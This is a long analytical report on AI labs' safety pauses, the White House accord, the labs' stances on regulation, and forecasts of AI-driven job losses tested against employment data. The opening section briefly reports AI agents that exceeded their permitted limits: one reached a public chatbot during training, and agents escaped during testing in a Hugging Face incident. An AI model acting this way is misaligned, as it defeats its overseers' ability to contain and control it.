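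After its two-week halt in August, OpenAI again suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom, linked this pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. OpenAI says the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

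These pauses cost money and took time, so they are better evidence of concern than any interview. They also show that a company can stop for weeks without losing its competitive position, which weakens the claim that pausing is infeasible, at least for short pauses. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop before an accident, or for as long as it took to solve a problem its rivals were ignoring.

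### Reactions to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither accepted the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would help against misuse by customers, but not against systems that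 escape during testing, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

According to thezvi, the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see how a model was trained may still notice a dangerous result, but will find it much harder to confirm that a company has slowed down.

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had given it some grounds for saying so, since he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He believes an American lead is what makes a slowdown safe. A Chinese official could reasonably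 dismiss an offer to slow down together that requires China to stay behind.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the American companies' most far-reaching joint safety commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, with Brockman signing for OpenAI. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, with an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

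Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It also has no common auditor or agreed way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and be judged mainly on whether its own controls work as intended, so an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but this doesn't commit any of them to supporting such a law.

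Two months later, Amodei wrote in an essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) links Amodei's essay to the coming change of power in Congress, where a binding law now has a better chance of passing.

### Which laws the companies support

By late 2026 most of these companies said they wanted regulation. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, also asked for international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Dublin that some companies needed to get over their allergy to regulation.

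AI companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe have not always supported particular bills meant to prevent it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Altman had signed the statement on extinction the year before, but OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

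A year later California adopted a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI didn't, and asked the state to accept companies' compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in December 2025, both companies welcomed it and also asked for a federal law. The companies gave more support to the bills that required less of them. A company that already publishes safety reports can easily meet disclosure rules, but liability for a catastrophe could ruin it.

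Even a law that a company supports may change little. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one as its own policy. He worries that companies will give the authorities one document and follow another.

The companies' responses to regulation can be compared in Europe, where they all faced the same choice. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. The Act binds all five companies whether they sign or not, so signing doesn't necessarily show support for it. In May 2023, days after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman said that OpenAI might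 leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

The main dispute in the United States is now whether a federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. A call for national rules can mean either a minimum that states may exceed or a single standard that they may not, so a company that calls for them without taking a position on preemption could be asking for more regulation than it faces today or for less. Amodei wants a minimum, which would leave states such as California, New York and Illinois free to keep their own rules and add to them in most areas. He opposes broad federal preemption and any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm.

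## Predictions of mass unemployment from AI researchers and executives

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Unlike his warnings of catastrophe, this forecast doesn't depend on anything going wrong. He described a future in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year", the government balances its budget and 20 per cent of people don't have jobs.

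Amodei reasoned that as AI companies kept improving their models, the models would match people at more and more office tasks. Customers at the time mostly used Anthropic's models to help with a job, but he expected them to start handing over the whole job, perhaps within two years. Axios, drawing on Amodei and others, wrote that employers would then stop creating junior posts, stop refilling them when people left, and finally replace the remaining staff. In a television interview that November, Amodei argued that AI was advancing faster and more broadly than earlier technologies. It had gone from the level of a smart high school student to nearly that of a smart college student in about two years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

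The upper end of his unemployment forecast doesn't fit well with his forecast for entry-level office jobs, half of which would be lost. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment is near 4 per cent. A rise to 10 per cent would put about 10 million more people out of work. If they had all lost entry-level office jobs, and made up half of everyone in such jobs, there would have to be 20 million of these jobs now, or about one for every eight workers, which is conceivable. A rise to 20 per cent would put 27 million more people out of work and require 54 million entry-level office jobs, nearly a third of the labour force, which is far too many. The higher figure therefore requires heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

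Amodei said only that AI "could" have this effect, so a low unemployment rate in May 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. His prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check than the one about unemployment, because no official statistic counts those jobs.

### How Amodei's forecast has changed

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than once (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work. By May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10 per cent and produce about ten times as much. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use more of it overall. In June he returned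 to the gloomier view that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he had seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's model, did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue, and that people still had to direct it and catch its mistakes. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because unemployment could stay flat until mid-2027 and still reach 10 per cent by 2030. Both work for Anthropic, so its commercial interest can't easily explain why their forecasts differ.

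In September 2026 Anthropic described three possible levels of disruption to American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gave a headline figure of one in five lost within four years. That isn't directly comparable with Amodei's figure of half, which covered only entry-level jobs.

### What other executives and researchers have predicted

Few of Amodei's peers have made forecasts that anyone could score. The table lists some of their public claims.

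| Speaker | Occasion | Claim | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | Jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" | No, it has no number or date |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | BBC, June 2023 | AI will not put many people out of work permanently | Hardly, it has no date |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Podcast, January 2025 | AI will probably be able to write code like a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Partly, but "mid-level" is vague |
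| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Conference, May 2025 | People will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Davos, January 2026 | AI may begin to affect entry-level jobs and internships in 2026 | Partly, but it gives no size |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Financial Times, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks in office work within 12 to 18 months | Yes, by August 2027 |
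| Geoffrey Hinton | Podcast, June 2026 | AI will replace the call-centre workers who deal with bills and complaints | Not without a date |
| Tao Lin, Anthropic | Interview, 2026 | AI will match or beat top experts in most fields by about the end of 2027 | Partly |

Suleyman makes the boldest of these claims, but it is about tasks rather than jobs. An accountant whose software does most of her tasks may keep her job and take on more clients. Huang and LeCun are the most reassuring, but their claims are no more precise than the ones they dispute. Huang's claim doesn't rule out mass unemployment, since one person using AI could replace ten workers.

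The economist Garicano wrote in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that Altman had been predicting a job apocalypse since at least 2015, but that the unemployment rate did not yet show one. Altman's 2023 remark, however, would be true if only one occupation disappeared. In a September 2024 essay, Altman was optimistic about where such change leads, writing that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That comparison covers more than a century, so it gives little indication of what happened to lamplighters in the decade after electric street lighting arrived.

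The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes economists' disagreement about future job losses without taking a side.

### How AI experts and the public compare

At least in 2024, most AI experts were less worried about jobs than Amodei. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compares the views of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States with those of a representative sample of 5,410 American adults. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024.

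| Answer about the next 20 years in the US | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will not make much difference to the number of jobs | about 33% | 14% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
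| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% |

Pew Research Center defined experts as people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work related to AI. The list included industry events as well as FAccT and AIES, the two ethics conferences that Margaret Mitchell noted were missing from the AI Impacts surveys. The response rate was 12 per cent. Two-thirds of the respondents worked at a college or university, 21 per cent worked in business, and 40 per cent were students.

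Only 21 per cent of the experts were women, and 36 per cent of the women expected AI to benefit the country, compared with 63 per cent of the men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50 per cent of the experts would have expected a benefit, still almost three times the public's share. Experts may also be generalising from their own prospects, since 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

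The 39 per cent of experts who chose "fewer jobs" were not necessarily predicting mass unemployment, since the answer could mean 1 per cent fewer or 50 per cent fewer. Most experts expected cashiers and truck drivers to lose jobs, but fewer than half expected fewer jobs in total, so many must have assumed that other work would make up the loss. Whether it would is a question about labour markets, and attending an AI conference does not give someone the expertise to answer it.

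Although the experts were optimistic, 56 per cent were more concerned that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much, about the same share as among the public.

### From capable machines to unemployed people

AI that can do a task puts people out of work only if several other things also happen. The table lists these conditions and who knows most about each.

| Link | What must happen for people to end up out of work | Who has the expertise |
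|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI does the task as well as the worker | AI researchers |
| Cost | It does so for less, including the cost of checking its work and correcting mistakes | AI researchers for the cost of running a model, employers for the rest |
| Adoption | Firms reorganise around it, and regulators, insurers and customers accept it | Managers, lawyers and economists |
| Demand | Customers don't buy enough extra of the cheaper product to keep the staff busy | Economists |
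| New tasks | Firms don't create enough other work that people still do better | Economists, with AI researchers on whether AI could soon do that work too |
| Retraining | Workers who lose their jobs can't move into other work quickly enough | Economists and people who run training schemes |

AI researchers' professional knowledge covers the first link and part of the second. Even the AI Impacts forecasts for full automation of labour (FAOL), which give dates of 2098 or later, concern only what machines could do. Researchers who predict unemployment make assumptions about the other four links, often without saying so.

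Adoption can be slow even when AI is cheap and capable. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Claude, expects nearly everyone to be unable to find work in the long run. Yet he told the research group Palisade Research that expert-level AI would not make everyone unemployed at once, according to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ việc làm*. Software can take over office work, but manufacturing, transport and personal services also need robots, automated factories and a lot of capital. Firms also have a reason to hesitate before replacing junior staff with AI, because a law firm that hires no trainees will eventually run short of experienced lawyers. It could try to recruit them from rivals, but only if the rivals keep training people.

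The hopeful version of his prediction that Amodei gave in May 2026 depends mostly on demand. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, one worker can produce what ten used to, so everyone keeps their job only if customers buy ten times as much. If wages make up half the product's price, saving nine-tenths of them lowers the price by only 45 per cent, even if the AI costs nothing. Few products would sell ten times as well at a little over half the price. If sales merely doubled, four in five of the workers would have nothing to do. Automating a smaller part of a job is much less dangerous, because if AI does a third of the work, sales need to grow by only half to keep everyone employed.

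Most people displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of work. Lin thinks this will stop happening because AI will learn the new jobs as well. His argument is stronger than a list of tasks that AI can do, since it gives a reason why AI might not follow the historical pattern. But it depends on the assumptions that AI will learn new work faster than firms invent it, and that people won't insist on human teachers, carers or entertainers. An AI engineer's expertise is of some help in judging the first assumption, but not particularly the second.

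Amodei's deadline matters as much to his forecast as the number of jobs lost. If a million clerks lost their jobs over twenty years, many would retire and fewer young people would take up the work. Losing the same jobs in two years would cause far more unemployment, because most of the clerks would need new occupations at the same time, and how long the unemployment lasted would depend on retraining.

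### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The ten-year deadline has now arrived, and the number of radiologists is still growing. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, grew by 55 per cent in the nine years after the forecast, to more than 400.

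Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither Bengio nor Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, objected on stage. Gans considers Hinton's prediction that AI would read the scans to be within his expertise, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right. Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding doctors' performance, but most systems look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day's work.

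The advice failed because automating radiology takes more than software that can read scans. Gans quotes an estimate that reading scans takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. Regulators require a new approval whenever a developer retrains a model, and insurers are reluctant to cover fully automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters understood computer vision but "didn’t really understand radiology".

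Hinton largely agrees. In 2025 he told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 podcast interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that cheaper readings had led hospitals to order more scans, so greater efficiency had not reduced the need for radiologists. He also admitted that his idea of the profession came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but no longer gives a date.

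Hinton now distinguishes between work for which demand grows as it gets cheaper, such as medical scans, and work for which it doesn't, such as answering complaints about bills, so he expects call-centre workers to lose their jobs. His interviewer replied that companies that let AI handle the simple calls have started giving staff more time for the difficult ones. Hinton has corrected his mistake about demand, but he may again be misjudging what the job involves.

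Gans argues that radiology should make people more confident that AI won't displace human workers, because the job looked so exposed, but this generalizes too much from one case. Radiologists are protected by licensing, unmet demand for scans, and AI tools that each do only one narrow task. A junior copywriter has none of these protections, and her employer can give most of her tasks to a general-purpose model. Radiology is better evidence about how reliable forecasters are than about other occupations. A leading scientist was confident in his forecast, his expert audience didn't object, and anyone who followed his advice gave up a well-paid career.

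### Taxes, income support and retraining

Amodei wants governments to prepare for job losses, starting with plain warnings so that people can reconsider their careers. He told Axios that workers should learn to use AI in their present jobs, which might slow their replacement, and that lawmakers should consider retraining programmes and taxes on AI companies. One idea was a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of companies' revenue from the use of their models, which the government would redistribute. By June 2026 he was also calling for wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

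He fears that without such measures, many people will become poor and inequality will become dangerous. Ordinary people have power in a democracy partly because the economy needs their work, and he thinks they will lose some of that power if many of them can no longer contribute.

A 3 per cent tax would be too small for the scale of unemployment he describes. If unemployment reached 20 per cent, paying $30,000 a year to each of the 27 million extra people out of work would cost about $800 billion. The tax would raise that much only if AI companies had annual sales of about $27 trillion, nearly the yearly output of the American economy. At 10 per cent unemployment, the cost would be about $300 billion and the necessary sales $10 trillion. The rate would have to be much higher, or most of the money would have to come from other taxes. In 2021 Altman proposed broader yearly taxes on the value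 of large companies and private land to fund payments to every adult citizen.

The right remedy also depends on whether displaced workers can find other jobs. Retraining and wage insurance help people change jobs, so they suit a labour market that adjusts, as McCrory describes. They would do little in Lin's scenario, where AI soon takes the other jobs too and only income support would still work. Lin would prefer to gain time by slowing research on advanced systems to about a quarter of its present pace. In July 2026, Anthropic promised $200 million for research on the labour market and on remedies including income support, retraining and better unemployment insurance. This research may help governments choose a policy, which only they can fund on the scale required.

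## Economists' forecasts and the employment data

Whether governments will need money on that scale depends on how the labour market responds to AI. Most economists expect slow change. Their survey responses suggest that the 10 to 20 per cent unemployment Dario Amodei thought possible by 2030 is possible but unlikely.

### What economists expect

In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of American economists whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries" over the next ten years. The panel was "rather unsure", according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* The statement did not quantify "substantial", so an economist who expected a rise of two percentage points and one who expected ten could both have agreed with it.

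When the job site Indeed asked economists about the next twelve months, 52 per cent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment, 35 per cent expected a net gain and 13 per cent expected no effect, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. They forecast that unemployment, then 4.2 per cent, would be about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2026. In November it was 4.0 per cent, so the forecast was too pessimistic, which shows that even economists' short-range forecasts can be wrong.

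Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 experts in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year, about half a percentage point above the usual medium-term forecasts. These respondents also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain.

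The economists also made forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. They gave a 14 per cent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, they expected economic growth of around 4 per cent a year and labour force participation of 55 per cent by 2050, down from about 62 per cent. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Amodei's lower figure implies about as many lost jobs, but twenty years earlier.

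The economists' worst cases are closer to Amodei's forecast. In the rapid scenario, the 10th percentile of their range for the participation rate was 54.7 per cent in 2030 and 45.5 per cent in 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The rate in November 2026 was 61.8 per cent, so the 2030 figure would mean about 20 million fewer people in the labour force. If they all kept looking for work, and so counted as unemployed, unemployment would be about 15 per cent, in the middle of Amodei's range. But this is the worst tenth of outcomes in a scenario with a one-in-seven chance, so the risk is very roughly 1 or 2 per cent.

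Experts in the study strongly favoured retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and universal basic income. The economists estimated that retraining would raise labour force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. That is about 2.8 million people, just over a quarter of the number of jobs they expected AI to eliminate.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist in 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* gives medians of 4 per cent for 2025 and 8 per cent for 2027. People would still be working during the assisted hours. If AI saved a quarter of that time in 2030, the saving would be 4.5 per cent of all working time, which employers could use to cut staff or to get more done.

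### Why economists expect smaller effects

Economists have heard warnings of mass job losses before. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* quotes the description of an old programme about computer chips, which predicted the loss of millions of jobs and asked why nobody was talking about it. Farming and manufacturing both came to employ a much smaller share of the workforce, and most people ended up in other work.

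They also tend to estimate the effects of AI task by task, as the economist Daron Acemoglu has done. In its simplest form, this method calculates the gain in output by multiplying the share of work that AI could affect by the share of that work that firms actually hand over and by the cost saving. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of the American economy but will raise output by only 1.5 per cent by 2035. For example, if firms hand over 15 per cent of the affected work by then and save a quarter of its cost (illustrative figures, not Arnon's), the gain is 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

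With those numbers, 6 per cent of all work passes to AI in ten years, equivalent to nearly 10 million American jobs, or about a million a year. The calculation of output assumes that the people who did this work find other work. A low estimate of economic growth therefore does not imply low unemployment, although at a million jobs a year, retirements and ordinary job changes could absorb much of the loss.

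Many AI researchers would reject the inputs. The share of work that AI can affect is based on judgements about systems like today's, and it would grow as they improved. Costs would fall too, and AI might speed up science, which the multiplication leaves out. If AI could affect 80 per cent of work, and firms handed over three-quarters of that and saved 60 per cent of the cost, the gain would be 36 per cent instead of 1.5, though the formula is reliable only for small changes, so the 36 is rough. Arnon's estimate for 2075 is a gain of 3.7 per cent. By then, according to the combined forecast in the latest AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will probably have been feasible for more than thirty years.

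But doubt about the technology is not the main reason economists expect small effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. One reason to expect moderate effects even from very good AI is that the work people still have to do limits total output. If AI did half of all work for free and people had to do the rest, output could at most double. Spread over twenty years, that adds 3.5 per cent a year to growth, which is enormous by historical standards but far from explosive. The argument fails if AI can soon do the other half as well, and economists have no special knowledge of whether it can.

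### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll records of the company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks, and compare workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

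Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap partly reflects growth in the other groups, so it is larger than the share of jobs lost. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 per cent in November 2025, but their figure adjusts for changes at each firm, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

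Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mainly to do tasks for them, and employment has not fallen where people use it more as a helper.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have added little to unemployment so far. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57 per cent of jobs held by people aged 22 to 25. Employment in those groups lagged by 21 percentage points, which comes to 12 per cent of this age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so if none of the missing workers had found other jobs, the loss would be about 1 per cent of employment.

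Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but they don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks to 9 points when they adjust for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, and to a statistically insignificant 8 when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have damaged the prospects of educated young people. The data can't separate this from the effect of AI. Language models are best at the sort of knowledge that people learn at university, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's effect.

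The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it could easily be due to chance. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and some young people may have gone to firms outside the sample. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ most in education, health care and public administration. Part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses.

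### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that a language model can help with are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, so a study that measures only exposure to AI may be picking up the effect of remote work. New staff need supervision and learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they are a worse investment when those colleagues work from home.

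Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared changes in hiring across occupations, regions and firms with more and less exposure to AI and remote work. High exposure to either one, analysed alone, predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

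The timing of the decline in junior hiring supports economists who doubt that AI caused it. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. The New York Fed makes a similar point about unemployment among young graduates. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

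Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a good reply, which is that young people's employment has also grown more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as those of bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP data as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams also measure different things, since ADP has payroll records and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler rely on résumés and job titles to decide who is junior. The junior share of hires can fall without any fall in the number of juniors, if firms hire a larger number of senior people.

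Neither team can randomly assign AI to some firms and remote work to others, which would settle the matter. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they explicitly don't rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets. The young workers' gap in the ADP data has kept widening since then, which is hard to explain by a change in working habits that happened in 2020. Still, remote work could have a delayed effect, and the two causes may work together. Deming thinks remote work broke office jobs into pieces that a machine could later take over.

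### Unemployment among graduates and in the whole economy

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not in further study in June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because graduate unemployment is always higher in summer. The rate was 7.3 per cent, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent that Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives for the period since 2022.

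Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49 and with young people who have no degree. They found no significant rise relative to either group, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

This result is compatible with the 19 per cent gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop counts as employed, so the number of young programmers can fall without any rise in unemployment. The survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect. And if AI hurt older graduates and young people without degrees just as much, comparing the groups would not reveal it. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for a test of this kind, and they warn that later graduates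 could do worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. One American study found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The safety report also cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers have no notice period, so their losses may be an early sign of what will happen to employees, or freelancers may just be unusually easy to replace.

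American unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 (ConsumerAffairs, *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*) to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*, 2026). This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year and the number in work hardly changed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, though these monthly figures are volatile and the Labor Department often revises them.

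The unemployment rate would not include people who had given up looking for work because of AI. They should appear among those outside the labour force who say they want a job, but that group shrank by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirements and tighter immigration. Even if all of the million people missing from the labour force had stayed in it and failed to find work, the unemployment rate would be only about 4.6 per cent.

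### What would bear out a forecast of 10 to 20 per cent

Amodei's five-year forecast period ends in May 2030, and unemployment has not risen in its first eighteen months. The number of unemployed, now 6.9 million, would have to grow by about 240,000 a month for the rate to reach 10 per cent by May 2030, or by about 650,000 a month for it to reach 20 per cent. The table shows the unemployment rate over the remaining period if the rise were steady.

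| Month | On the way to 10% | On the way to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 (actual) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| December 2027 | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| December 2028 | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| December 2029 | 9.3% | 18.1% |
| May 2030 | 10% | 20% |

Unemployment need not rise steadily, and Amodei's reasoning suggests that the rise would speed up as the models improved. A rate below 6 per cent at the end of 2028 would therefore not refute the lower figure. To reach that figure, unemployment would have to rise by more than four points in 17 months, about as fast as it did in the recession of 2008 and 2009. But a rate below 6 per cent would come close to refuting the higher figure, which would require a rise of 14 points in the same period. Even the closures of spring 2020 raised unemployment by only about 11 points.

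A rate of 10 per cent would not prove him right about the cause. Unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and a recession brought on by higher interest rates could raise it to that level again. If AI were responsible, job losses should be heaviest in the occupations most exposed to it, and the economy should keep growing despite them. In an ordinary recession, output falls and construction workers are among the first to lose their jobs.

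The unemployment rate could also stay low because people stop looking for work, so the share of adults who have a job is worth checking too. That share is now about 59 per cent. At today's participation rate, 10 per cent unemployment would reduce it to just under 56 per cent, and 20 per cent unemployment would reduce it to 49 per cent. Ageing will lower the share anyway, but only slightly if the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study is right that participation will fall to 61 per cent by 2030. With unemployment still at 4 per cent, the share would then be between 58 and 59 per cent. If it is in that range in May 2030, Amodei's forecast will have failed by either measure.

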